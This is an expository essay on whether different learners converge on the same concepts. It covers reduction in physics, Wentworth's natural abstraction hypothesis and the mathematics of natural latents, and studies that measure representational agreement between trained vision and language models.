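Statistical mechanics also needs an assumption about the past. The laws of particle motion work in both directions of time, so they can't by themselves explain why entropy rises towards the future and not the past. The usual explanation adds the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Critics of reduction are right that this assumption doesn't follow from mechanics, but if it is true, it is a fact about the universe and not an observer's choice.

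The limits that connect theories raise another difficulty. A limit is singular if what happens *at* the limit differs in kind from what happens on the way there. For example, the equation ε*x*² + *x* = 1 has two solutions for any small positive ε, but only one when ε is zero, because the other goes to minus infinity as ε approaches zero.

If we treat the wavelength of light as zero, light travels in rays. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Real light has a small wavelength, so the brightness is finite and fine fringes appear beside each line. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, argues that we need both theories to understand the fringes, because they are wave effects arranged around a shape that only ray theory reveals. The wave equation does imply the fringes, so his argument is about explanation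 and doesn't show that the wave theory fails. Still, someone who knew only the equation might never think to look for that shape.

The relation between Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity is also less direct than textbooks suggest. If we let the speed of light grow without limit, Einstein's single measure of distance in spacetime splits into separate measures of time and space. To make this limit exact, physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometrical form that Newton never used.

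Some philosophers conclude that each scale has its own ontology, meaning its own list of what exists. Ladyman and Ross hold a version of this view. The cases above support it for useful concepts, but they don't show that the scales are unconnected.

Batterman's best example even shows how a connection between scales can make one of them autonomous. When we heat a sealed container of liquid and vapour close to the critical temperature *T*c, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as (*T*c − *T*)^0.33. In some magnets, the magnetisation disappears with the same exponent, although magnets and boiling fluids have little in common. Physicists explain this by repeatedly replacing groups of neighbouring particles with averages, which removes nearly all the differences between the two systems. They have to choose how to form the groups, and a bad choice will hide the result. But the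 exponent doesn't come from that choice, because experimenters can measure it without forming any groups.

This also answers part of Kim's objection. The pattern has very different physical realisers, but findings about one can be projected to another, and physics explains why.

### What learners at different scales would share

Some AI researchers expect the categories of different learners to converge closely, and think that any sufficiently capable learner will find the same structure in the world. A favourite example is the energy of a gas, which they treat as a natural latent. But if, as the physics above suggests, each scale has its own concepts and no smooth path leads from one set to the next, then learners that observe the world at different scales need not end up with the same categories.

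The objection refutes the claim that all capable learners will share one set of categories whatever they observe. A learner that follows individual molecules and one that reads a thermometer have different data and different things to predict. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater deals with an area full of ants. The bird needs a category for single insects, but the anteater may need only something like "ants here".

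But the objection doesn't count against convergence at a single scale. Two learners that both read thermometers and pressure gauges and have to predict what the gas will do face the same patterns. If anything, Fodor's argument gives some reason to expect them to agree, since it implies that there are reliable generalisations at that scale for them to find. They may still disagree, as Jones and Brown show. Whether today's models agree for this reason or because they learn from human-made data is a separate question.

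Learners could also converge on a patchwork of theories. If two learners observed the world at every scale and had to predict events at each one, both might learn about molecules, temperatures and prices, and about where each concept stops working. They would share many sets of categories instead of one. To refute this weaker claim, a critic would have to show that the categories within each scale are so loosely constrained that capable learners would choose different ones. The thermodynamics examples don't show this, because the two chemists disagree only while they have different instruments.

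Suppose we train a network to predict each cell's next state in the Game of Life from the cell and its eight neighbours. There are only 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, so the network can learn them all and never make a mistake, without needing the category "glider". If researchers found nothing in the network that stood for gliders, they could not conclude that gliders are unreal or that the network had got something wrong.

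Now suppose a second network has to predict whether a cell will be on forty ticks later. Influences can spread by one cell per tick, so the answer may depend on any of the 6,561 cells in an 81-by-81 square. If the grid is empty except for a few gliders that never meet, the network can make the prediction much more easily by finding each glider and moving it ten cells along its diagonal. Training would then favour the category "glider", and it would be a mistake to dismiss that category as the network's invention just because nothing in the game's rule corresponds to it.

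In principle, the first network could also do the second network's task if we fed its predictions back into it forty times. It would get every cell right without representing a glider, but it would have to do far more calculation. If we allowed it only one step, it would start to make errors because it lacks the category of glider.

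## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its mathematics

A glider is a short description that lets an observer predict a distant part of the grid. In 2021 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that most of the physical world allows short descriptions of this kind, and that capable learners tend to find the same ones. He called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. The hypothesis combines three claims:

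- **The world allows good summaries.** Most of the detail in a system makes no predictable difference far away from it. A mouse running from a cat has no use for the movements of single hairs, but it does need the cat's position and direction.
- **People's concepts are such summaries.** "Cat" and "temperature" keep roughly the information that matters at a distance.
- **Other learners will find them too.** Many kinds of mind, including artificial neural networks, will come to use roughly the same abstractions.

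The first claim could be true even if nobody existed, and it doesn't imply the other two, since people might overlook many good summaries and a network might find those instead. Wentworth cares about the third claim because, if it is true, researchers who look inside an AI system can expect to find concepts they recognise, perhaps even a concept of what people value.

### What survives at a distance

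Wentworth's early argument for the first claim uses the children's game of telephone, in which a message passes along a line in whispers. Let *X*₀ be the original message and *X*ₜ what the player in position *t* hears. Each player hears only the one before, so nobody can recover information that an earlier player lost:

*I*(*X*₀; *X*₁) ≥ *I*(*X*₀; *X*₂) ≥ *I*(*X*₀; *X*₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The players' information about the original message never increases along the line and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each player passes on nearly everything they still know about the original. If the players garble the wording but always get one name right, only the name survives a long line. Collisions in a gas scramble the details in much the same way, but a conserved quantity such as energy survives.

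In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out a full proof of this result and argued that it shows less than Wentworth had suggested. It doesn't show that the surviving information is small, since careful players could pass on the whole message. It also concerns the limit of infinite distance, whereas ordinary concepts describe things that matter nearby, such as how fast a gear is turning. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint about a related theorem that needed infinitely many variables. He wrote that he could learn nothing about windows from it, because there are only finitely many windows.

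Wentworth largely accepted these points, and his later work with David Lorell avoids infinite limits.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, single out some of these variables as natural. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

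- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ: there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

If an artist draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to a friend, who adds her own purple lines, then the green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture. This condition, called redundancy, ensures that the latent includes only what the pictures share. The latent also leaves out nothing they share, because it satisfies a second condition, mediation: for someone who knows the green lines, the purple lines in one picture don't help in guessing those in the other.

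A natural latent is therefore both a smallest and a largest variable of its kind. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the second 1,000. It is also the largest piece of information that someone could calculate from either batch alone.

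### When one agent's variable is a function of another's

Two people can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, a problem that Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two such agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same two parts. Each uses a hidden variable that meets the mediation condition, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. They show that Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of Λᴮ, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

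The "if" part follows in four steps.

1. Alice's variable is a natural latent, so Λᴬ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).
2. Fix any value of Bob's variable. Given that value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
3. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if they never vary. (If two independent dice always matched, each would have to land on the same number every time.)
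4. So each value of Bob's variable goes with exactly one value of Alice's.

The "only if" part holds because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his hidden variable. This meets the mediation condition trivially, since once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her variable must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally have used *X*₂, so her variable must also be a function of *X*₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

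We have to assume that Alice's variable mediates, because otherwise it could be a constant. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that a constant such as "always 7" is a function of anything Bob might use but explains nothing.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob may keep track of much that Alice ignores, and then she can't work out his variable from hers. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and they differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

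Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more in practice. We can measure the errors in bits. Let *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₁) be the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains on average for someone who knows *X*₁, and let *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λᴮ) be the information that the parts still share once we know Bob's variable. Then

*H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λᴮ) + *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₁) + *H*(Λᴬ | *X*₂).

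If all three errors on the right are small, Bob's variable almost determines Alice's. The result holds for finite amounts of data, so Soares's objection about windows doesn't apply.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone flips it an even number of times and splits the flips into two halves. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Whether it meets the redundancy condition depends on the number of flips.

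| Flips in each half | Chance of guessing the bias wrong from one half | Remaining uncertainty about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 0.41 bits |
| 10 | 2% | 0.065 bits |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.0005 bits |

Suppose Alice's hidden variable is the bias, which has one bit of uncertainty. With ten flips in each half, the theorem guarantees that any variable of Bob's that mediates exactly leaves at most 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the bias. With one flip in each half, the limit is 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the original one bit. Bob could then take the first flip as his hidden variable, and anyone translating it into Alice's would be wrong 20% of the time.

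When each half contains one flip, no other variable is an exact natural latent either. The two flips differ 32% of the time, so the only variable that either flip alone always determines is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the flips correlated. The bias is the same throughout, but it becomes a natural latent only as flips accumulate.

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they explain test scores by hidden traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies the standard model for this, which is also a very simple neural network. Even when researchers know how many traits there are and have chosen the axes, the test scores do not uniquely determine the values of the traits.

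If the coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, no number of flips would determine it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of such a coin. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or more tails. So a rough version of the bias is a natural latent, although the exact number is not.

The exact number does meet a weaker condition, that once we know one batch, the other adds almost nothing about the bias. *$500 Bounty Problem* asked whether, whenever a variable meets the weaker condition, there must be another that meets the stronger one nearly as well. The answer matters because the weaker kind is easier to look for in data. An attempted proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, appeared in August 2025 but contained an invalid step. Harwood described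 work on the problem with Jeremy Gillen in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, and in August 2026 *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presented a new proof.

According to a comment on the new proof, we can compare the total errors of the two variables, but if we require the new variable to mediate at least as well as the old one, its other errors may be many times larger.

### Gases, dogs and trees

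The hypothesis works best for a gas. In a closed container near equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from any region with enough molecules. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact state of one region is practically no help in predicting the state of a distant one, because collisions have scrambled the details. The regions must be some distance apart because neighbouring ones affect each other directly. Similarly, once we know the energy of an isolated gas, knowing its exact state at one time is practically no help in predicting its state much later.

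Soares explains why this favours convergence. Suppose we want to predict the velocity of a particular molecule after a long time. Unless we know the starting state precisely enough and can simulate every collision, we have to use a probability distribution that depends only on the average energy. Without the full simulation, even a mind far more intelligent than ours could do no better, because no other quantity improves the prediction. It would therefore need the concept of energy, or something equivalent, just as we do.

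Even for gases, the natural variable depends on which parts we compare. Two bodies of gas separated by a sliding wall that blocks heat end up at the same pressure, but their temperatures may differ. A fixed wall that lets heat through equalizes their temperatures but not necessarily their pressures. If we freeze a gas into a rigid block, its position and orientation also become natural latents, since we can work out where the rest of the block is from any piece of it. Pluralists would expect this variety, but once we have chosen the parts, the physics determines which variables are natural.

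Dogs are harder because we can't treat each dog as one part. We couldn't learn from a three-legged dog that dogs usually have four legs. Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem for repeated rolls of a die by grouping the rolls into large batches, and we can group dogs the same way. From either of two random samples of 1,000 dogs, we could learn the usual number of legs, the range of sizes and the DNA that dogs share. Once we know these general properties, we can learn little more about one sample from the other, so the general properties of dogs are approximately a natural latent.

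But nobody has this whole summary in their head. The shared genome alone takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and people had the concept of a dog long before they knew about DNA. At most, then, people use "dog" to refer to a summary they mostly don't know.

There is also a circularity, because someone who samples dogs must already know which animals are dogs. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ordinary clustering algorithms solve the same problem by assigning animals to groups, recalculating each group's typical properties, reassigning the animals and repeating until nothing changes. The process usually ends in one of a few arrangements. These depend on what we measure, but defenders argue that dogs form a group whether we compare faces, barks or genomes. This answer works well for dogs but less well for the two species of fruit fly that biologists at first could not tell apart by looking.

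Another approach treats the features of a single animal as the parts and "is a dog" as the latent variable. We can identify a dog from its face, bark or DNA alone, so the redundancy condition is easy to meet. The mediation condition is harder to meet because dogs with small paws tend to have high-pitched barks, so paw size helps predict the bark even when we know the animal is a dog. We could add the breed to the variable, but then we would have to be able to identify the breed from the bark alone, and usually we can't.

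"Tree" has the same difficulty. Two branches of one tree will both have needles or both have broad leaves, and the fact that it is a tree doesn't explain the match. One proposed remedy is a hierarchy in which "fir" summarises what firs share, "acacia" summarises what acacias share, and "tree" summarises what the types have in common. This seems sensible but needs further theorems, because the guarantee for Alice and Bob covers only one level.

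### From the theorem to the hypothesis

The theorem requires learners to agree exactly in their predictions, which real learners never do. In comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, its authors acknowledge that the result can fail when the agreement is only approximate. They have a different version of the theorem, based on the shortest programs that generate the data, that avoids this problem.

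Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal concepts. Suppose each email goes to two recipients, and one email in a thousand has an attachment of 10,000 random bits. Alice thinks that both recipients get the same attachment, and Bob thinks that they get unrelated ones, so their predictions differ in at most one case in a thousand. Alice's natural latent is the content of the attachment, if there is one, while Bob only needs to keep track of whether there is one. Her variable therefore contains, on average, 10 bits that can't be determined from his, though the translation still works for the other 999 emails.

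A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined from each part alone and accounts for everything the parts share. Many everyday concepts depend on how parts combine. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, or from one of three objects on a floor that there are three. Wentworth has suggested that we should be able to recognise a dog from most random samples of, say, 2% of its atoms. But he notes that the simple version of this idea fails, because one can construct artificial systems where samples of that size reveal a fact but smaller ones give no information about it. He considers this an open problem.

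Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that Bob's variable contains enough information to work it out, not that Bob uses it. Bob might memorise *X*₁, just as a network can learn the Game of Life's 512 cases and predict the next tick without representing gliders.

Translating one mind's concepts into another's may also be infeasible in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a function that is easy to compute but would take impossibly long to reverse, like those used in cryptography. The output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can recover the input from it. The theorem could therefore hold for two minds that could never translate each other's concepts. Wentworth agreed that the theory needs to account for how minds encode abstractions, and said he was working on it.

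There are also too many natural latents for any mind to learn them all. If the general properties of dogs are a natural latent, so are those of grey dogs and of three-legged grey dogs. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect learners to pick out natural latents. A system with limited memory should prefer the smallest summary that still supports its predictions, and a system that has to cope with missing inputs should prefer information it can get from several places. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't infer from them which of the many natural latents a given system will learn.

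To answer that, we need theorems about learning. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove one for a training method that rewards a network for giving related inputs similar representations while keeping the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. They consider worlds whose hidden variables change over time by fixed rules, with some random noise. If the hidden variables also follow a bell-shaped distribution, the network recovers them, up to a simple change of axes. Among these worlds, the guarantee holds only for that distribution. The result is much closer to what the hypothesis needs, but it also shows how much a proof has to assume about the world and the learner.

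Experiments could settle some of this. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that Wentworth had not yet run any major ones, although he regarded the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. He replied that he was still looking for the right definitions and ran small experiments when they helped with that. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work on the programme full time. A co-author of *Natural Latents* comments that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

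### Who chooses the parts?

Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner show that a different division can change the natural latent. Suppose two particles on a line are always together, at either +1 or −1. Each particle's position reveals the other's, so the shared position is a natural latent. But we could also describe the particles by their average position, which is +1 or −1, and the distance between them, which is always 0. These two numbers share no information, so the only natural latent between them is a constant. Both descriptions are of the same particles, and physicists regularly use both.

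Wentworth replies that physics favours some divisions over others. Because causes act locally, it makes sense to treat what happens in different places as different parts, rather than mix the states of five distant places into one variable. He adds that how we describe what happens within each place makes no difference, as long as the description loses no information.

This improves on an unrestricted choice of language, because locality is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how anyone classifies things. A realist can use it against at least some of Goodman's artificial vocabularies. But it doesn't settle every case. As Jenner pointed out in response, the average position of many particles is a reasonable variable, even though it mixes the states of distant places. Locality also gives little guidance about concepts such as "debt" or "prime number", which don't correspond to regions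 of space.

### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. Their senses matter, since a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Their goals matter too. For example, two programs might each be able to flip pixels in a six-by-six grid that starts out randomly black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

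The essay concludes that learners will converge only if they have similar senses, environments, limitations and goals. With that many conditions, the hypothesis is little more than the claim that identical systems form the same concepts.

A defender replied in the comments that only the shared environment is essential. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their science improved. The defender agreed that it would count against the hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided that the systems could pursue a wide range of goals. Less capable systems should use a subset of the natural abstractions. A system could avoid them altogether, for instance by simulating every particle, but it would need vastly more computing power or data.

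The pixel game is weaker evidence than it looks, because its pixels start out random. The colour of one pixel gives no information about any other, so a natural latent has nothing to summarise. The example shows that goals can produce categories where there are no natural ones, but not that goals would override existing structure, as they would have to in a gas.

But the defender's reply makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two systems use different concepts, someone can always say that one of them wasn't capable enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify in advance what counts as capable and which abstractions they expect. Soares, who shares many of Wentworth's hopes, is less optimistic. He guesses that once we loosen the definition enough to include windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and a mind's design, training and goals will largely determine which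 ones it uses.

### Natural latents that are not natural kinds

Even if the hypothesis is true and every capable learner finds the same natural latents, some of these would not be natural kinds in the realist's sense. The green lines in the two pictures are a natural latent because an artist copied them, but they support no predictions about anything else. The blueprint for Khalidi's useless widgets is also a natural latent, since a few widgets reveal it and it accounts for what all the widgets share. Defenders reply that such cases are arbitrary because we chose to compare unimportant objects. That is fair, but then the two conditions need to be supplemented with an account of which objects are worth comparing.

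Laws depend on minds, since people make them and can change them. But many police officers, judges and citizens act on the same laws, so an observer can learn the laws from any large enough group of these people. An alien studying a human city would benefit from a concept of its laws. To change those laws, the alien would have to persuade the police and the courts, since sorting its observations differently would leave the laws the same.

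## Measured agreement between trained models

Researchers can test part of the natural abstraction hypothesis by comparing the representations of trained networks, but they can't compare them number by number. An image model may turn a photograph into a list of 768 numbers, while a language model turns the photograph's caption into a list of 4,096, and no number in one list corresponds to any number in the other. Even two networks with the same design usually learn different coordinates if they start from different random weights.

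### Comparing models that share no coordinates

Researchers get round this by comparing relations between items. They take *n* photographs with captions, give the photographs to one model and the captions to the other, and record how similar each model makes every item to every other. This gives each model a similarity matrix, or kernel, a table with *n* rows and *n* columns whose entries are

*K*(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ),

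where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's vector for item *i*. If all the vectors have the same length, this product is larger the more closely two of them point in the same direction. The two tables are the same size however many coordinates each model uses, and rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves its table unchanged.

Comparing tables therefore means ignoring rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim of convergence can't be true or false until someone specifies which differences to ignore. If we also ignored every reversible stretching and squeezing of the space, almost any two representations of 1,000 items would count as the same, provided each model had at least 1,000 coordinates. If we instead required identical distances, hardly any two would.

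The best-known score in this debate uses only each item's closest neighbours. Let *N*ᴬ(*i*) be the *k* items closest to item *i* in model A, and *N*ᴮ(*i*) the *k* closest in model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of these neighbours that the models have in common, averaged over all items:

score = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

For a small example, suppose each model places five items on a line, at these positions:

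| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Sledge | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image model** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| **Text model** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

The image model puts the wolf beside the sledge, perhaps because both appear in snow. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

| Item | Image model | Text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 |
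| Wolf | sledge, dog | dog, cat | 1 |
| Sledge | wolf, dog | car, wolf | 1 |
| Car | sledge, wolf | sledge, wolf | 2 |

The models share eight neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.8, while two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) = 0.5 on average. With *k* = 1 the score is 0.6 and the chance level is 0.25. With *k* = 4 any two models score 1, because every other item is then a neighbour. A score therefore means little without *k* and *n*. It also doesn't reflect how far apart items are. The car is five units from the sledge in one model and one unit in the other, but this difference doesn't change the score.

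Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table instead. It subtracts the averages from each table, multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by the overall size of the two tables. The result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers had found signs of agreement between networks for years. For instance, they could join the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another with a linear map, and the combined model still worked. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues collected such findings and proposed that networks trained for different objectives, on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs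 and sentences are shadows of the same world.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. The models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar neighbours for photographs of places, and the weaker models varied more. Next they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the images. The score reached only 0.16, which is about sixteen times the chance level but far below 1. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

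Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of agreement between models. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. Larger models can compute more functions and so are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which may stop large models from using their extra capacity in different ways. These explanations are plausible, but they apply to general-purpose models. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that only predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that only keeps a car in its lane. They also mention another cause, researchers' preference for designs that imitate people and suit the available hardware.

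They also described an idealised world in which models for images and text would agree exactly. Many training methods reward a model for telling which observations occur close together. The best similarity for that purpose, apart from a constant, is

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If beaches and boats occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose each event has exactly one image and one caption. The images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so both models arrive at the same table. Colour offers a real example. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they occur together in images and another from language models, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

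Real images and captions don't match one to one, because no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the agreement, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem. In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published proofs of the hypothesis for a family of training methods. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of those proofs.

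### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models might score higher even if they had no more in common than smaller models.

One is width, the number of coordinates. In a very wide space, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The tables of two unrelated wide models both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts this as a match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for randomly paired items,

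chance CKA = √(*D*ᴬ · *D*ᴮ) / (*n* − 1),

where *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which each model spreads the items. With 1,024 items, two models with an effective dimension of 50 score about 0.05 by chance, and two with 300 score about 0.29. The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, since its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

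The other reason is that models have many layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond. Researchers therefore often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model this way produces 768 scores. The best of 768 scores is likely to be higher than the best of 50 simply because there are more to choose from.

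Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles they know what scores the procedure gives when no real correspondence exists, and they set a threshold that such scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

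(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. The models agreed increasingly about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances.

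The positive half of this result has held up better than the negative half. Shi and colleagues showed that calibrating the best score can itself remove a trend. Some layers of large models have a very high chance level, and these layers set the threshold even if the real agreement is in other layers. For four families of language models, the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score changed as follows:

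| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures can't settle the question because each comes from only three model sizes.

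The trend in neighbours is also less certain than it looks, because the way researchers treat extreme values in the vectors can determine whether larger models seem to converge or diverge. Huh and colleagues capped these values before comparing the vectors. With the cap, agreement on neighbours in the middle layers of BLOOMZ rose with model size (correlation 0.84). When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, agreement fell with size (correlation −0.92).

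Shuffling also can't remove agreement that comes from the models' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Even an untrained network tends to give similar texts similar vectors, so two untrained networks can agree about real texts without having learned anything. This matters most when both models receive the same input, and is a less likely explanation of agreement when one receives photographs and the other captions.

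### From a thousand items to fifteen million

With only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match for a photograph of a sports car might be a lorry because the collection contains no other sports car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, or from an average of more than one shared neighbour per query to about one for every twelve queries.

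When *k* was kept at 1% of the items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The original test had used *k* = 10 with 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it had measured agreement at this coarse level. The trend for better language models to agree more with vision models also depended on *k*. With a million items, it disappeared at *k* = 10 and returned when *k* was 1% of the items.

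Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse structure but have not converged on one representation, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In their example, the vision model searches a large collection and finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same model of car. The two items are different, though both are good matches.

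The figures can also be read more favourably, because agreement rose relative to chance as the collection grew. The ten nearest of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 15 million are the closest 0.00007%, which is a far harder test. The original agreement of 0.135 was 14 times the chance level, while the remaining 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level of 10/15,000,000. Koepke and colleagues put the remaining agreement at about 800 times chance, but that figure fits a collection of one million.

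However, Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently. Two models need little in common to match those. The favourable reading also doesn't explain why models of the same kind agree so much more. In the same collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast when they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images. The score at *k* = 10 fell steeply between a vision model and a language model, less between two vision models, and hardly at all between two copies of one language model trained from different starting weights. So a finer test partly explains the fall, but a vision model and a language model also differ in detail more than two models of the same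 kind do.

To see where models differ, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and had another model caption the photographs. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.82 between vision models from different families and about 0.95 between closely related ones. The correlation between image and text models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. When the researchers replaced each category with its average, the image-text correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The agreement between image and text models was also concentrated in a few broad directions. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three main directions of variation in each model, but 0.55 with all of them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250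 words, so missing information was probably not the whole explanation for the gap.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories and disagree within them, but one of their own results suggests that the contrast is less sharp. When they ranked only pairs within a category, agreement between image and text models was 77–85% of that between vision models, about the same share as for category averages. The models therefore agree substantially within categories too, though not on which few items are closest.

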